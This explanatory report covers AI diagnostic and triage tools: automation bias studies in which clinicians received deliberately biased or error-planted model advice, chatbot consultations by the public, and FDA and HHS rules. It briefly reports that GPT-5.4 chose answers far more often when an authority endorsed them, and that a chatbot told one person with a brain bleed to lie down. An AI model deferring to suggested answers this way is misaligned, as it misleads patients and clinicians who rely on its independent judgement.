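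These results concern diagnosis, mostly of everyday illness, so they don't show that the interview prevents under-triage. In another 2026 study, AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, took histories from 100 urgent-care patients after clinic staff had excluded anyone who needed emergency care.

A question is worth asking if an answer could change the advice. Suppose that 1% of people with a certain kind of headache have a bleed around the brain, and that the threshold for sending them to hospital is 2%. If a "yes" to "Did the pain peak within seconds?" multiplies the odds by 10 and a "no" divides them by 5, the probability becomes about 9% after a "yes" and 0.2% after a "no". A "yes" would change the advice, so the system should ask. For the woman with chest pain, whose probability is already 5%, a question that could lower it only to 3% would delay the same advice. But judging questions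 one at a time can miss cases where two answers together may change the advice, though neither would alone.

Much of the burden of asking questions falls on patients. If a compulsory interview led 5% of users to give up before receiving any advice, they would include 10 of the 200 people with emergencies in the chest-pain example. The system should therefore ask first about symptoms that could send someone straight to hospital, and stop as soon as one answer is enough.

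## Does the clinician or patient using the system catch the error?

Having a clinician make the final decision protects patients from misleading cues only if the clinician notices when the system is wrong. Hospitals and developers often cite this safeguard, but people tend to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. Researchers first described this tendency, called *automation bias*, in aviation. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, as when a doctor sends the woman with chest pain home because a model labeled her symptoms as panic. It can also cause errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no prompt appeared, as when a nurse overlooks sepsis because the software raised no alert.

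### Clinicians working with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two cases without help and six with a model's prediction. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used. The results below combine figures from HealthDay and Healthcare Dive.

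| Help the clinicians received | Change from baseline | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | about −9 points | about 64% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and explanations did not significantly reduce that harm. If the same effects held in a hospital where the model misled clinicians about one patient in 20, average accuracy would still rise by about two percentage points, even though the patients with the misleading cue would be worse off than without the model.

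Clinicians can also come to trust a system that uses a shortcut because it is right about most patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong this often in time, so these figures don't predict what happens in practice.

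### Wrong advice from a language model

Two randomised trials have since tested advice from language models. In the 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

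Doctors who received only correct advice chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases. Doctors who received wrong advice in three of the six cases were right in 76.1% of all six. If the second group did as well as the first when the advice was correct, they were right in only about 62% of the cases where it was wrong.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the other doctors. Another study suggests that wrong advice also does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer to advice more when it is harder to check.

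The 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI. All 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in its answers for three of the six cases. Half also saw its accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal and a numerical rating based on the average judgement of three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings evidently helped, though the true benefit could be small.

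Evidence from routine care is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment, because the researchers did not plant any errors.

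### When the doctor and the model share a cue

An error caused by the panic label would probably be harder to catch than a planted one, because doctors use the label too. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people with panic disorder arrive with chest pain, and 50 of them have a cardiac cause. A doctor and a model each attribute the pain to panic in 40% of the cardiac patients and 90% of the others.

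| Who attributes the pain to panic | Cardiac patients (of 50) | Other patients (of 950) | Probability of a cardiac cause in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Doctor and model, with unrelated errors | 8 | about 770 | 1.0% |
| Doctor and model, with identical errors | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

The doctor's opinion alone leaves the probability at 2.3%, above the 2% threshold from the earlier example, so it does not justify cancelling the work-up. If a second opinion with unrelated errors agreed, the probability would fall to 1.0%, and cancelling would be reasonable. But a model that weighs the same cues in the same way as the doctor agrees every time, so the probability stays at 2.3%. A doctor who mistakes this agreement for independent confirmation will send all 20 of these cardiac patients home. The doctor also sees no disagreement that might have prompted a second look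 at the ECG.

Combining a doctor and a model helps most when they fail on different patients. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found this pattern in chest X-rays of people with suspected acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was more accurate on easier images and the physicians on difficult ones. When the model read the images first and referred the ones it was unsure about to physicians, the two together did better than either alone. This arrangement would not help with the panic label if the label made the model confident, because the model would not refer the case to a physician.

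The traffic light in the 2026 trial has a similar weakness. Other language models may well recognise an error a researcher planted, but they are less likely to flag one they would make themselves. In Srirag and colleagues' triage study, the six models tended to make the same mistakes. A doctor who asks a chatbot to confirm a suspicion can also lead it to agree, since GPT-5.4 was far more likely to choose an answer when an authority had endorsed it. None of these trials compared shared errors with unshared ones, so they don't show how much harm shared cues do in practice.

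### When the cue is one no doctor would use

No doctor would diagnose pneumonia from a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, so a doctor who can see that the model relied on one is more likely to notice the error. A heat map might show this as a bright spot in the corner, but a risk score alone doesn't show what the model used.

Clinicians can miss even a visible cue, however. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but accuracy barely recovered. Perhaps the clinicians did not study the highlighting closely, or assumed that the highlighted features were relevant. *Cognitive reshaping* warns that explanations can sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

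An explanation is even less likely to help the doctor catch an error caused by the panic label. A chatbot that writes "probably a panic attack, given her history of panic disorder" has fully disclosed the cue it used, but the doctor may find the reasoning sensible. A more useful explanation would also list the evidence against panic and the tests that are still missing.

### What patients leave out, and what they emphasise

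When people consult a chatbot at home, there may be no clinician to check the advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people manage on their own. The study asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations. For each situation, they chose among five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each situation, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

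| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Participants missed correct answers both because the model did not receive or use all the relevant details and because they did not pick out its good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 39% of conditions correct. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a chatbot. Participants with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and all groups tended to underestimate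 the urgency.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Details that participants did include could also mislead the model. In two conversations, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other.

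Several participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which suggest a harmless explanation before the model has received the evidence. Small differences in wording may also have mattered. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but the chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some participants did notice a mistake and redirect the conversation.

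The participants were reading about symptoms rather than feeling them, and the models date from 2024, so newer ones may ask better questions. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, it chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for the real people, and its results only weakly predicted theirs. More recent research also uses simulated patients, in Zuo and colleagues' study and in most of Srirag and colleagues' conversations, and they may likewise be a poor guide to what real patients would say.

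### What American rules assume about human review

American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions. The current version was issued on 29 January 2026 and was still listed as final in September. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) also treated it as current on 3 November.

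In the guidance, the FDA acknowledges that human review can fail because of automation bias. It says this bias increases in urgent situations, when people have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the exemption's condition on independent review. Software that analyses medical images fails a separate condition, and the exemption does not cover software that advises patients. A tool that predicted whether the woman would have a heart attack in the next 24 hours would remain a regulated device.

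For less urgent decisions, the FDA relies more on the clinician. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a professional to review. Such software may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A cue like the panic label makes this risky because it can make a dangerous alternative look less probable than it is. The agency also recommends telling clinicians how the developers built and tested the software, where it may perform poorly and what patient information is missing. That could help a doctor spot missing tests, but Jabbour and colleagues' results give little reason to expect disclosure alone to prevent errors.

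The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use it, and received hundreds from patients, care providers and companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The paper is not draft guidance and does not commit the agency to any policy. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it treats a function under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts autonomously. It also considers how to weigh under-triage against over-triage and whether advice to patients is inherently riskier. Developers would first test a device on benchmarks, then show that it works under real or clinically representative conditions. The second step matters because neither benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted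 the failures that Bean and colleagues found.

In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a separate regulation under the Affordable Care Act (45 CFR 92.210) that prohibited health programmes receiving federal money from using "patient care decision support tools" to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. From May 2025, it also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these traits and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. This describes the rule as adopted. It may have changed by late 2026, and the current Code of Federal Regulations would show any amendments.

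The 2024 rule placed these duties on the organisation, so a hospital could not leave the problem to the treating doctor. A psychiatric diagnosis might count as a measure of disability, and the hospital would then have to consider how a triage tool uses the panic label. Checking the inputs for race would not have flagged the cost-based algorithm described earlier, but the general ban on discrimination could still apply to it.
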